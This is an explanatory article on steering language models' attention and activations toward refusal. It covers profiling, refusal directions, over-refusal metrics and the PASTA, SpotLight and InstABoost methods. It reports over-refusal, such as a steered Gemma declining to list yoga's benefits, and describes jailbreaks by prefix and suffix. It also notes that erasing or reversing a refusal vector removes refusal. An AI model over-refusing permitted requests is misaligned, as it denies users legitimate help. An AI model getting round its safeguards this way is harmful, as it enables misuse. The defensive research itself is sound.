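# Steering attention and activations to make language models refuse harmful requests

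## What it means to steer a model toward refusal

Companies train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon. Steering is a way to strengthen that behaviour after training. Whoever runs the model changes some of the numbers it computes while producing a reply, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Attention steering changes how much the model draws on particular parts of the prompt. Activation steering changes the model's internal vectors, usually by adding another vector to them.

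A harmful query is a request the model's developer wants the model to refuse. A benign query is one the model should answer, including requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux server. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers a harmful query it would otherwise refuse.

The main reason to steer a model toward refusal is to counter jailbreaks, and an early experiment shows why steering looked like a plausible defense. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave harmful instructions to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. It refused 99% of the plain instructions, 65% when the prompt also told it to open with "Sure here's", and 16% when the instructions carried a nonsensical suffix of the kind that an automated search produces. Under both attacks, a simple linear measurement of the model's internal activations still separated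 harmful from harmless instructions with more than 90% accuracy. The network therefore contained the information that the request was harmful, but that information did not control the reply. Steering is meant to make it do so. Two attack strings tested on one model from 2023 are weak evidence for a general rule, but most later work starts from the same idea.

### Inside the model

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, the list has 1,600 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this process as a residual stream, in which each token has one running vector, and every layer computes something from it and adds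 the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Mechanically, a refusal is a reply in which tokens such as "I" and "cannot" had the highest probabilities at the start.

Each layer has a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information from one token to another. For the token at position $i$, a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to get a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (The query vector is an internal quantity and has nothing to do with a user's query.) The head then computes

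$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. The operation on the left is the softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $j$ never exceeds $i$ because a token can draw only on itself and on earlier ones. The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. One more learned matrix, the output projection, stretches it to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it there.

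In a prompt of three tokens, "safely", "pick" and "locks", an attention head at "locks" might compute scores of 0, 1 and 2 after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Real value vectors have many entries, but here each is a single number, 10 for "safely", 1 for "pick" and 0 for "locks". The output is then 0.09 × 10 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.67 × 0, or about 1.1. Although "safely" has by far the largest value, its low weight means it adds only 0.9 to the output.

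### Where the methods intervene

An engineer who wants more of "safely" in that output can change the attention weights. Multiplying the weight on "safely" by ten, then rescaling so that the weights again sum to one, raises its share from 0.09 to 0.50 and the output from 1.1 to 5.1. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this kind, PASTA, which reweights attention in selected heads toward text that a user has highlighted. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, the output is always an average of values that the prompt already supplies, here never above 10. If none of those values favours refusal, no choice of weights will make the head's output favour it. In practice, attention steering therefore needs a written safety instruction in the prompt to steer toward.

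The engineer can instead leave the weights alone and alter the head's output. Tripling it in the example gives 3.4. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) does this by multiplying the output projection of selected heads by a constant. This technically edits a weight matrix, but dividing by the same constant undoes it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, add a fixed vector to the outputs of selected heads. The choice between multiplying and adding matters for benign queries. Multiplying scales what the head has already computed, so tripling a head that is nearly inactive on a harmless question changes little, whereas an added vector has the same size for every question.

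The residual stream itself is the most common site for activation steering, according to *MetaSteer* (2026). The operation there is a single addition,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha r$$

in which $r$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. With a vector for refusal, a positive strength pushes the model to refuse and a negative one pushes it to comply. Every later layer takes the altered vector as its input. That makes the site convenient, and it also means that one addition can disturb many computations that have nothing to do with safety, which *MetaSteer* counts as a limit on how specific such steering can be. *LocUS* (2026) responds to this kind of side effect by confining the added vector to selected heads.

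A steering vector added to the residual stream works mostly without redirecting attention, even though the altered activations feed into the queries and keys of every later head. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with refusal vectors while holding all attention weights at their unsteered values, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. The vectors worked mainly by changing the information that heads copied, rather than the positions they copied it from. Results about activation steering are therefore weak evidence about attention steering, and vice versa.

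### Counting refusals

Over-refusal is the refusal of a benign query. In an example from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a steered Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The usual measures are simple fractions:

- Attack success rate (ASR) = harmful queries that the model answers ÷ all harmful queries
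- Defence success rate (DSR) = 1 − ASR
- Over-refusal rate (ORR) = benign queries that the model refuses ÷ all benign queries

A low ASR is good, but the easiest way to get one is to refuse everything. The table compares two hypothetical models with Vicuna-13B under the suffix attack. The Vicuna figures come from Zou and colleagues, converted into these terms. Their test had 500 instructions, half of them harmful.

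| Model | ASR | DSR | ORR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B, suffix attack, no steering | 84% | 16% | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B, suffix attack, steered by addition | 19% | 81% | 8% |

The model in the second row has a perfect ASR, but nobody would use it. Under attack, steering lowered the ASR from 84% to 19% and added six points of over-refusal, which seems a reasonable trade. But most traffic does not consist of attacks, and on plain prompts the same steering raised the ORR from 6% to 14% while the ASR stayed at 1%. That would mean 8,000 additional refusals per 100,000 benign queries.

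Averaging the share of benign instructions followed and the share of harmful ones refused can hide excessive refusal. Zou and colleagues use this average, which gives a model that refuses everything a score of 50, not far below the 56.6 of the unsteered Vicuna under the suffix attack. Li and colleagues faced the same problem in their work on truthfulness, because a model could answer "I have no comment" to every question and never state a falsehood. They multiplied the truthfulness score by a score for informativeness, so a model that always gives that answer scores zero.

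The meanings of the labels also vary from paper to paper. Cheng and colleagues report an "ASR" on harmless prompts too, where a low value means that steering has induced over-refusal. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, report a compliance rate on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for excessive caution. Compliance with a benign prompt is roughly the complement of over-refusal. ASR figures are also not comparable when they come from different judges. Arditi and colleagues compute one score by checking replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and another by using a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether replies are unsafe. A garbled reply to a harmful query may contain neither an apology nor dangerous content, in which case the first method counts it as a non-refusal and the second counts it as safe.

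Over-refusal is only one part of benign performance, which also includes accuracy, relevance and fluency. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used an added vector to reduce toxic language in OPT, an older open model. Toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8 and relevance to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329. With LLaMA-3, disfluency rose only slightly, from 6.3 to 6.7, but the reduction in toxicity was also slight. An ORR would not have detected any of these changes, because the model kept producing text throughout.

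### Why steer instead of retraining

A developer who finds a weakness in a model can train it further, which remains the standard way to change behaviour permanently, but steering is more convenient. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares it with fine-tuning, which needs training infrastructure and can damage unrelated abilities. Steering updates no weights, and an operator can turn it up, down or off between requests. It also needs little data. Arditi and colleagues computed their vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and used 32 more of each to choose among the candidates. An operator who learns of a new jailbreak could plausibly be testing a repair the same day.

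Adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, is even quicker. But its effect depends on phrasing, as Ostermann and colleagues note of prompting in general, and a jailbreak is also text that competes with those instructions. Steering acts inside the model, where the attacker's words have only an indirect effect.

The repair does not carry over to the next model, though. Cheng and colleagues found their best simple refusal vector at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B. Each model requires its own profiling, the search for the right heads, layers or directions.

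Steering requires access to the model's internals. PASTA needs access only to the attention scores of the chosen heads, while activation steering needs to modify the activation vectors. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet ordinarily can do neither. Steering is therefore a tool for the developer, or for whoever hosts a model with public weights, and it protects only while that party controls the computation. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out or reverse it to make the model refuse less. When Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, its compliance with a set of 500 harmful instructions rose from 0% to 100%.

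### From truthfulness to refusal

The main techniques date from 2023. In June, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along directions associated with true statements. It raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on the TruthfulQA benchmark. In August, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition. They took the difference between a model's activations on a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the residual stream to change the sentiment or topic of the text. Representation engineering followed in October, and its applications included the Vicuna experiment. Steering toward refusal is therefore as old as the field, though it was then a minor application beside honesty, emotion and bias. In November, Zhang and colleagues introduced PASTA and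 tested it on four tasks: producing JSON output, replacing pronouns, naming a person's occupation from a biography, and accepting a changed fact. They did not design it as a safety measure, and none of the tasks contained a harmful query, so their results do not show whether PASTA makes a model refuse.

Refusal became a separate research topic in June 2024, when Arditi and colleagues reported that in 13 open chat models, adding a single vector, the refusal direction, could cause refusal and erasing it could stop refusal. With the vector added, the models also refused harmless requests, and much of the later work tries to fix this. Kwon and colleagues list CAST, which steers only when the model's activations meet a condition, AdaSteer, which varies the strength with the query, SafeSwitch, which relies on a trained detector, and AlphaSteer, which learns a form of steering meant to leave benign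 inputs almost untouched. The problem isn't fully solved. When Kwon and colleagues set up CAST's condition on Llama-3.1 and gave the model ordinary mathematics problems, many of the problems met the condition for refusal steering. Kwon and colleagues were proposing a competing trigger, which did better in the same comparison.

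## Profiling a model on harmful and benign queries

Before steering a model, an engineer has to choose where to intervene. LLaMA-7B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, and a steering vector could go into any of its 32 layers. Profiling narrows the choice. The engineer collects harmful and benign queries matched in topic and wording, runs the model on them, ranks the candidate heads and layers, and checks the top candidate on queries not used in the ranking.

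Candidates for steering can be ranked by behaviour or by activations. In behavioural profiling, the engineer steers one candidate at a time and measures how the replies change. This is slow, but it directly tests the effect of steering on the replies. Contrastive profiling involves no steering. It records the model's activations on harmful and benign queries and compares them. This is much faster, but the differences it finds may not be what makes the model refuse.

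### Choosing and matching the queries

Most studies take their queries from a few public collections. Arditi and colleagues drew their 128 harmful training instructions from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and their 32 harmful validation instructions from HarmBench. Their harmless instructions came from Alpaca, which contains everyday requests such as "Put together a memorial day speech". They also removed any overlap between the training, validation and test sets. Papers from 2026 still use similar data. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also uses 128 harmful instructions for training and 32 for validation, with benign instructions from Alpaca, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares 450 AdvBench prompts with 450 from Alpaca.

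These collections differ in much more than harm. The harmful queries include requests for viruses and phishing messages, while the benign ones include requests for grammar exercises and speeches. Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, one for refusal and one for computing as a topic. Harmful queries about hacking average (4, 3) and benign queries about grammar average (1, 0). The difference is (3, 3), so the computing entry is as large as the refusal entry. If the benign queries were also about computing, they might average (1, 3), and the difference would be (3, 0).

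*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. The difference between the classes' average activations picked up the questions' topic and how current their subject was. A probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations, mainly isolated the opening words of a refusal. The model is very small, and its refusals were admissions of ignorance rather than safety refusals, but the calculations aren't specific to small models or to that kind of refusal.

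*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a query set designed to avoid this. Each item is a group of four queries that share a topic and a form. One should be refused on safety grounds, one asks for something the model cannot know, and each of these has a control that the model should answer. For example, a template might ask how to find the phone number of some target. Swapping a sensitive target for a harmless one turns the harmful query into its own control, with almost every word unchanged. The candidates covered 20 topic categories. Filtering left 384 pairs of refusal queries, and further checks on the controls left 269 groups of four. Of these, 213 passed a behavioural test, which required all six models to refuse both refusal queries and answer both controls.

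That last filter suits the study, which aimed to analyse refusal where it works properly. The remaining queries are good for extracting a direction, but they are a poor test of it for someone building a defence, because the filter discards every harmful query that a model answered and every benign query that a model refused.

Another approach is to divide the two sets by the model's response instead of by harmfulness. Kwon and colleagues sampled 2,500 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and split the harmful prompts by whether the unsteered model refused or complied. Both sets are harmful, so harmfulness mostly cancels out, though the refused prompts may well be more blatant. In one experiment, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) holds the query fixed. The model wrote five refusals and five affirmative replies to each query, and 200 pairs remained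 after a second model checked them. Using the same query for both replies cancels out topic exactly, but the activations come from text that already contains the reply, so the vector could capture how refusals are worded as much as what leads to them.

Refusals of harmless questions are also rare in natural data. Cheng and colleagues produced them by adding an instruction before each question to treat it as dangerous, then removed by hand the examples that had not come out as intended.

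### PASTA's head search

PASTA, which turns attention toward highlighted text, is the best-known case of behavioural profiling. To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks. They used the four tasks on which they also tested the method.
2. Steer a single head, leave all the others alone, and measure the model's accuracy on each task.
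3. Repeat this for every head, which gives one ranking of all the heads per task.
4. Keep only the heads that appear in the top $k$ of every ranking.

In symbols, with $R^{(i)}_{1:k}$ for the best $k$ heads on task $i$ and $m$ tasks, the chosen set is

$$\mathcal{H} = \bigcap_{i=1}^{m} R^{(i)}_{1:k}$$

On LLaMA-7B, setting $k$ to 300, 400 and 500 left 25, 53 and 86 heads, respectively. If the four rankings were independent, the intersection at $k = 400$ would contain about 24 heads by chance, since 1,024 × (400/1,024)⁴ ≈ 24. The actual count of 53 suggests that some heads help across tasks, but that a fair number may have been selected by chance. Selection still matters, since Zhang and colleagues found that steering all the heads at once on the JSON task made the model do worse than with no steering.

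The search takes a lot of compute. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so four tasks of 1,000 examples each require 1,024 × 4 × 1,000, or about 4.1 million, evaluations. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) notes that even one task of that size takes over a million forward passes on Llama-3.1-8B, and it reduced the profiling to a few examples for its own comparison.

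*Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) reduces the number of tests by steering whole layers first, keeping the best six of 32, and testing single heads only within those. That takes 32 + 6 × 32 = 224 tests instead of 1,024, or about 0.9 million examples in the case above. Profiling without steering takes even less compute. In a study of obfuscated computer code, *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) records how much attention each head already gives to the relevant parts of the prompt and keeps roughly the top quarter in each steered layer. This assumes that the heads that already attend to the right text are also the best ones to steer, which is plausible but can't be established from the recorded attention alone.

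It isn't clear that the full search is worth the extra time. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that it takes about two hours, compared with one or two minutes for a quicker selection method. On Qwen3-4B, the full search scored 8 to 15 points higher on three of five measures but much lower on the other two, 47 against about 95. Two hours is manageable for a model of that size. The larger concern is that the full search can still select attention heads that fail on part of the task.

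A more basic problem for refusal is that PASTA's search ranks heads by task accuracy, such as how much they increase the rate of valid JSON or correct pronouns. A published list of PASTA heads therefore doesn't show which heads strengthen refusal, and the engineer has to run the profiling again with refusals as the score. The intersection may then be unnecessary, because its purpose is to find heads that transfer between tasks. On GPT-J, the other model in the study, heads chosen for a single task averaged 93.3, compared with 85.2 for the intersection.

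### Ranking heads for safety

Counting the harmful queries refused instead of measuring accuracy is not enough either. The numbers below are invented and give the increase in refusal rates from steering each head alone.

| Head (invented example) | Rise in harmful queries refused | Rise in benign queries refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 points | 1 point | 14 points |
| B | 25 points | 20 points | 5 points |

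B ranks first on harmful queries alone, but A ranks first on the difference between harmful and benign queries. A is almost certainly the better choice, because B mostly makes the model refuse more often whether or not the query is harmful.

The plain difference counts one wrongly refused benign query as exactly as bad as one wrongly answered harmful query. A more general score is

$$s(h) = \Delta_{\text{harmful}}(h) - \lambda\, \Delta_{\text{benign}}(h)$$

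where each $\Delta$ is the rise in the refusal rate when head $h$ is steered and $\lambda$ sets the price of over-refusal. In the example, A wins whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.53. Traffic is a reason to set it high. If 1% of 10,000 queries are harmful, head A stops 15 more of them and turns away 99 more benign users. Head B stops 25 more and turns away 1,980. Someone guarding against a rare but catastrophic misuse might still accept that, and nothing in the profiling can settle the question for them.

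The harmful queries also need to be ones the model currently answers. Chat models already refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, so no head can raise the refusal rate on them by 15 points. A ranking of heads for defence should use jailbroken queries, where the refusal rate has room to rise. Many contrastive recipes instead drop the harmful queries that the model fails to refuse.

Generating a full reply for every head and query is slow, and Arditi and colleagues describe a faster proxy. It adds up the probabilities of the few tokens that usually open the model's refusals, such as "I", to get $P$, and computes the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. If the result is positive, the model is more likely than not to begin with a refusal token. The proxy needs one forward pass per query, but a helpful reply can also begin with "I", so it is still worth checking the final candidates on complete replies.

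### The difference in means

Contrastive profiling for activation steering usually comes down to one subtraction. Let $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ be the residual-stream vector at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model processes query $t$. Arditi and colleagues compute

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{benign}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{benign}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

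The resulting vector points from the benign average to the harmful average, and its length is the distance between them. Adding the vector at full length moves a typical benign query to roughly where a typical harmful one lies.

There is one such vector for every layer and every position. The positions that Arditi and colleagues considered are the formatting tokens that a chat template places between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Llama-3 8B has five of them and 32 layers, which makes 160 candidates. They scored each candidate on the validation sets in three ways:

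- how far erasing the vector from the residual stream suppressed refusal of harmful queries;
- how far adding it induced refusal of harmless queries;
- how much erasing it changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless queries.

They chose the vector with the strongest effect on the first score, as long as adding it made refusal more likely than not and the disturbance on harmless queries stayed small. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only promote a particular word. Selection took about an hour for the largest models, which have 72 billion parameters. The chosen layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the network (21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B) to more than three quarters (62 of 80 in Qwen 72B). In nine of the 13 models, the best position was the last token before the reply.

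This procedure serves research into how refusal works, and an engineer who uses it to build a defence should change it. It ranks vectors by the effect of erasing them, whereas a defence adds them. The selected vector for Llama-3 70B had a log-odds score of 0.126 when added, or a refusal probability of about 53%, while the one for Llama-3 8B scored 7.7. The test also counts refusals of harmless queries as successes, because they show that the vector can cause refusal. A defender wants a vector that makes the model refuse jailbroken queries but still answer harmless ones, and none of the three scores measures that.

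Other papers choose the layer more simply. *EmoRSS* (2026) trains a probe at every layer to tell refused queries from answered ones and takes the layer with the highest ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused query scores above a randomly chosen answered one. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses fixed layers at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth. Fixed fractions look risky because the best layer varies widely between models. A probe adapts to the model, but it measures only how well a layer separates the queries. A layer can separate them without controlling the reply, as happened in the jailbroken Vicuna.

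When a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, researchers can also compute a vector from the reasoning tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes one vector from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from an average over every token of the reasoning.

### What profiling can mistake for refusal

Subtracting the activations for benign queries from those for harmful queries gives whatever distinguishes the two sets. If the model refuses every harmful query and answers every benign one, we cannot tell from the data how much of that difference reflects harmfulness and how much reflects refusal.

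Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using harmful queries that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used three open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template that follows it. At the end of the instruction, the answered harmful queries were closer on average to the other harmful queries, and the refused harmless ones were closer to the other harmless queries. At the end of the template, the queries instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

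The same subtraction therefore gives different vectors at positions only a few tokens apart. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction averaged about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For comparison, new instructions that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while those it accepted averaged −0.14.

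Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal vectors do different things. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness vector moved the answers toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left them at "No". This is fairly strong evidence that the vectors have different functions, at least in models of this size. With ordinary prompts, though, both can produce refusals. On Llama 3 the harmfulness vector made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions and the refusal vector 100%, so an engineer who only counts refusals could confuse the two. On the other two models the harmfulness vector had a much weaker effect.

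The vector is best taken from the end of the template if the aim is to cause refusal, and from the end of the user's message if the aim is to detect harm. Published "refusal directions" may mix harmfulness and refusal in different proportions. The directions that Arditi and colleagues selected for both Llama-3 models come from the fifth token before the reply. This token immediately follows the user's message, close to where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness. It is also best to profile with the exact template that the deployed model will use. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens after the instruction, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96% to 59%.

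A refusal direction isn't necessarily specific to safety. Son and colleagues computed one vector from safety refusals and another from "cannot know" refusals, each against its matched controls. At the layer where the two vectors were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. A probe trained on safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. Steering toward safety refusal may therefore make a model more likely to decline factual questions, so a benign set should include some.

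The same kind of error appears when the candidates are parts of the network instead of directions. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends every token through a few of them. One way to profile such a model is to look for experts that the router chooses more often on harmful prompts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this on GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B, each with three different system prompts. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, counted how often each expert was the router's top choice over the last five tokens, and took the difference between the two sets. They then compared that difference with how well a steering vector from each expert changed refusal.

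An expert's routing difference was hardly related to its steering effect, with rank correlations from −0.35 to 0.32 across the nine combinations of model and system prompt. Experts with a large routing difference steered significantly better than randomly drawn ones only on GPT-OSS 20B. The study steered models away from refusal, so the result applies to defence only by analogy. It also counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, although GPT-OSS uses four and weights them almost equally, so a finer count might do better. Marbut and colleagues suggest that their measure picks out experts that detect harm, while other experts produce the refusal. The same distinction may also apply to attention heads.

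### Held-out queries and hidden over-refusal

The best of a thousand candidates ranks first partly by luck, so the last step tests it on new queries. This test often includes too few benign queries. With only 32, each refusal changes the over-refusal rate by about three points, so head A's one-point increase in over-refusal would be too small to measure. Even if the model refused none of the 32, the true rate could be as high as 9% under a standard 95% confidence bound.

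The main defect of the usual benign sets is that they contain few queries that sound dangerous, and adding more queries of the same kind would not fix this. A question about how many hours a person should sleep does not test for over-refusal. Arditi and colleagues also dropped harmless instructions from their validation and test data if the unsteered model was already more likely than not to refuse them. This keeps the comparison clean, but a study of over-refusal needs those instructions. Suppose that 5% of a service's benign queries sound dangerous and that steering makes the model refuse 40% of these. The model would then wrongly refuse 2,000 of every 100,000 benign queries, but a validation set without queries that sound dangerous would show an over-refusal rate of zero.

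The omission affects the vector as well as the test. If alarming words such as "kill" occur only in the harmful queries, the difference in means will include the model's response to those words, and steering will push the model to refuse based on vocabulary. Including benign queries with the same words, such as the one about killing a Linux process, would cancel that part. Zhao and colleagues took their refused harmless queries from XSTest for this reason, and collections of harmless queries that resemble harmful ones are now a common way to measure over-refusal.

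*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines systems that answer from retrieved documents, where contaminated text among the documents can make a model refuse a benign query. The study profiles the model on benign queries that the model answers, benign queries that it refuses because of such text, and harmful queries. The steering vector is the average activation for the answered benign queries minus the average for the refused ones, so it points away from over-refusal. An engineer can compute this vector only after finding benign queries that the model wrongly refuses.

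## Steering attention toward an instruction: PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost

After choosing which heads to steer, or deciding to steer all of them, an engineer must then choose how hard to push their attention toward the instruction. PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost each use a different formula for this. All three need the target text to be marked in the prompt, which for refusal would be a safety instruction. But the methods are meant for instructions of any kind, so most of the results below concern formats, facts and emotions.

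### Three ways to raise an instruction's share

Let $S$ be the set of tokens in the instruction and $a_{ij}$ the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The instruction's share of the attention is then

$$\psi_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

PASTA leaves the weights on the instruction alone, multiplies all the others by a small number $\alpha$, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

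$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & j \in S \\ \alpha\, a_{ij}/C_i & j \notin S \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \psi_i + \alpha(1-\psi_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and apply the rule only in the heads that profiling selected. After the rescaling, this has the same effect as multiplying the weights on the instruction by 100. If one word of the instruction had twice the attention of another, it still does. They chose to multiply because adding a large constant to each weight would have made the weights nearly equal.

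SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduced, covers every head in every layer but acts only where the instruction's share is below a target $\psi^*$. It changes the scores that go into the softmax. With $s_{ij}$ for the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the rule is

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log\frac{\psi^*}{\psi_i} \quad \text{if } j \in S \text{ and } \psi_i < \psi^*$$

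and all other scores stay as they were.

InstABoost also covers every head and every layer, but it adds the same constant $B$ everywhere. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, give the rule as

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + B \quad \text{if } j \in S$$

The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding $B$ to a score multiplies its exponential by $M = e^B$. $M$ is chosen between 1 and 20.

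Take an attention head where the instruction holds 10% of the attention and the rest of the prompt holds 90%.

- PASTA multiplies 0.90 by 0.01, which gives 0.009. The total is now 0.109, and the instruction's share is 0.10 ÷ 0.109, or about 92%.
- SpotLight with a target of 30% multiplies 0.10 by 3, which gives 0.30. The rest is still 0.90, so the total is 1.20 and the share is 25%.
- InstABoost with a multiplier of 5 turns 0.10 into 0.50. The total is 1.40 and the share is about 36%.

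SpotLight falls short of its target because raising the attention on the instruction also raises the total. To go from a 10% share to exactly 30%, it would have to multiply the instruction's attention by about 3.86 instead of 3. Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the general formula for the new share, $\psi^*/(1 + \psi^* - \psi_i)$, where $\psi_i$ is the starting share and $\psi^*$ is the target. With a 30% target, the new share is always between 23% and 30%.

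All three rules multiply the instruction's part by some number $m$ and rescale, so a single formula covers them:

$$\psi'_i = \frac{m\,\psi_i}{m\,\psi_i + 1 - \psi_i}$$

They differ in how $m$ depends on the head. The table shows the instruction's new share in heads where it started with 1%, 10% or 30%.

| Method | Heads steered | $m$ | From 1% | From 10% | From 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | selected | 100 | 50% | 92% | 98% |
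| SpotLight, target 30% | all | 0.3 ÷ current share | 23% | 25% | 30% |
| InstABoost, M = 5 | all | 5 | 5% | 36% | 68% |

SpotLight increases attention most in heads that give the instruction little attention and leaves alone those that already attend to it. InstABoost does roughly the opposite. It raises a head with 1% of its attention on the instruction to only 5%, so the head's other functions mostly continue. Guardieiro and colleagues therefore skip head selection, arguing that a small constant multiplier hardly changes heads unrelated to the instruction. PASTA's multiplier is so large that the instruction dominates even heads that gave it very little attention, so the choice of heads matters much more.

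### PASTA's results from 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, which predate most current chat models. They tested two versions on each model, selecting the attention heads using either profiling data that included examples of the task being tested or data from only the other three tasks.

| Average score over the four tasks | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (the plain prompt) | 67.3 | 45.0 |
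| Few-shot (three worked examples in the prompt) | 73.5 | 59.7 |
| PASTA, test task left out of profiling | 85.9 | 77.8 |
| PASTA, test task included | 95.5 | 85.2 |

The PASTA paper's main reported result is a gain of 22 points for LLaMA-7B over few-shot prompting. However, the few-shot prompt contained only three examples, while PASTA's heads were selected using 1,000 labelled examples of the same task. When the test task is left out of head selection, the gain is about 12 points, which better indicates how PASTA would perform on an instruction it had not been profiled for. Much of this gain comes from the changed-fact task, where LLaMA-7B ranked the new fact above the old one 58.5% of the time without steering and 98.8% with it.

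Putting asterisks around the instruction, a simpler alternative to steering attention, lowered LLaMA-7B's average from 67.3 to 49.4. The drop may have more to do with the models of the time than with asterisks, because in a 2026 test on Llama-3.1-8B they raised the average slightly, from 70.0 to 71.4.

An early sign of damage appears in the JSON task but not in the averages. The model reads a short biography and has to give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. Zhang and colleagues scored both whether the output was valid JSON and whether it contained the right occupation. The last column below is the second score divided by the first.

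| JSON task | Valid JSON | Correct answer | Correct among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, zero-shot | 60.0% | 54.9% | 92% |
| LLaMA-7B, PASTA, task left out | 88.2% | 49.1% | 56% |
| LLaMA-7B, PASTA, task included | 96.6% | 85.1% | 88% |
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 28.8% | 25.1% | 87% |
| GPT-J, PASTA, task left out | 46.7% | 34.7% | 74% |
| GPT-J, PASTA, task included | 91.5% | 18.6% | 20% |

With PASTA, GPT-J almost always produced valid JSON but gave the wrong occupation four times out of five. With few-shot prompting, the same model produced valid JSON 84.2% of the time and gave the correct occupation far more often, 72.7% of the time.

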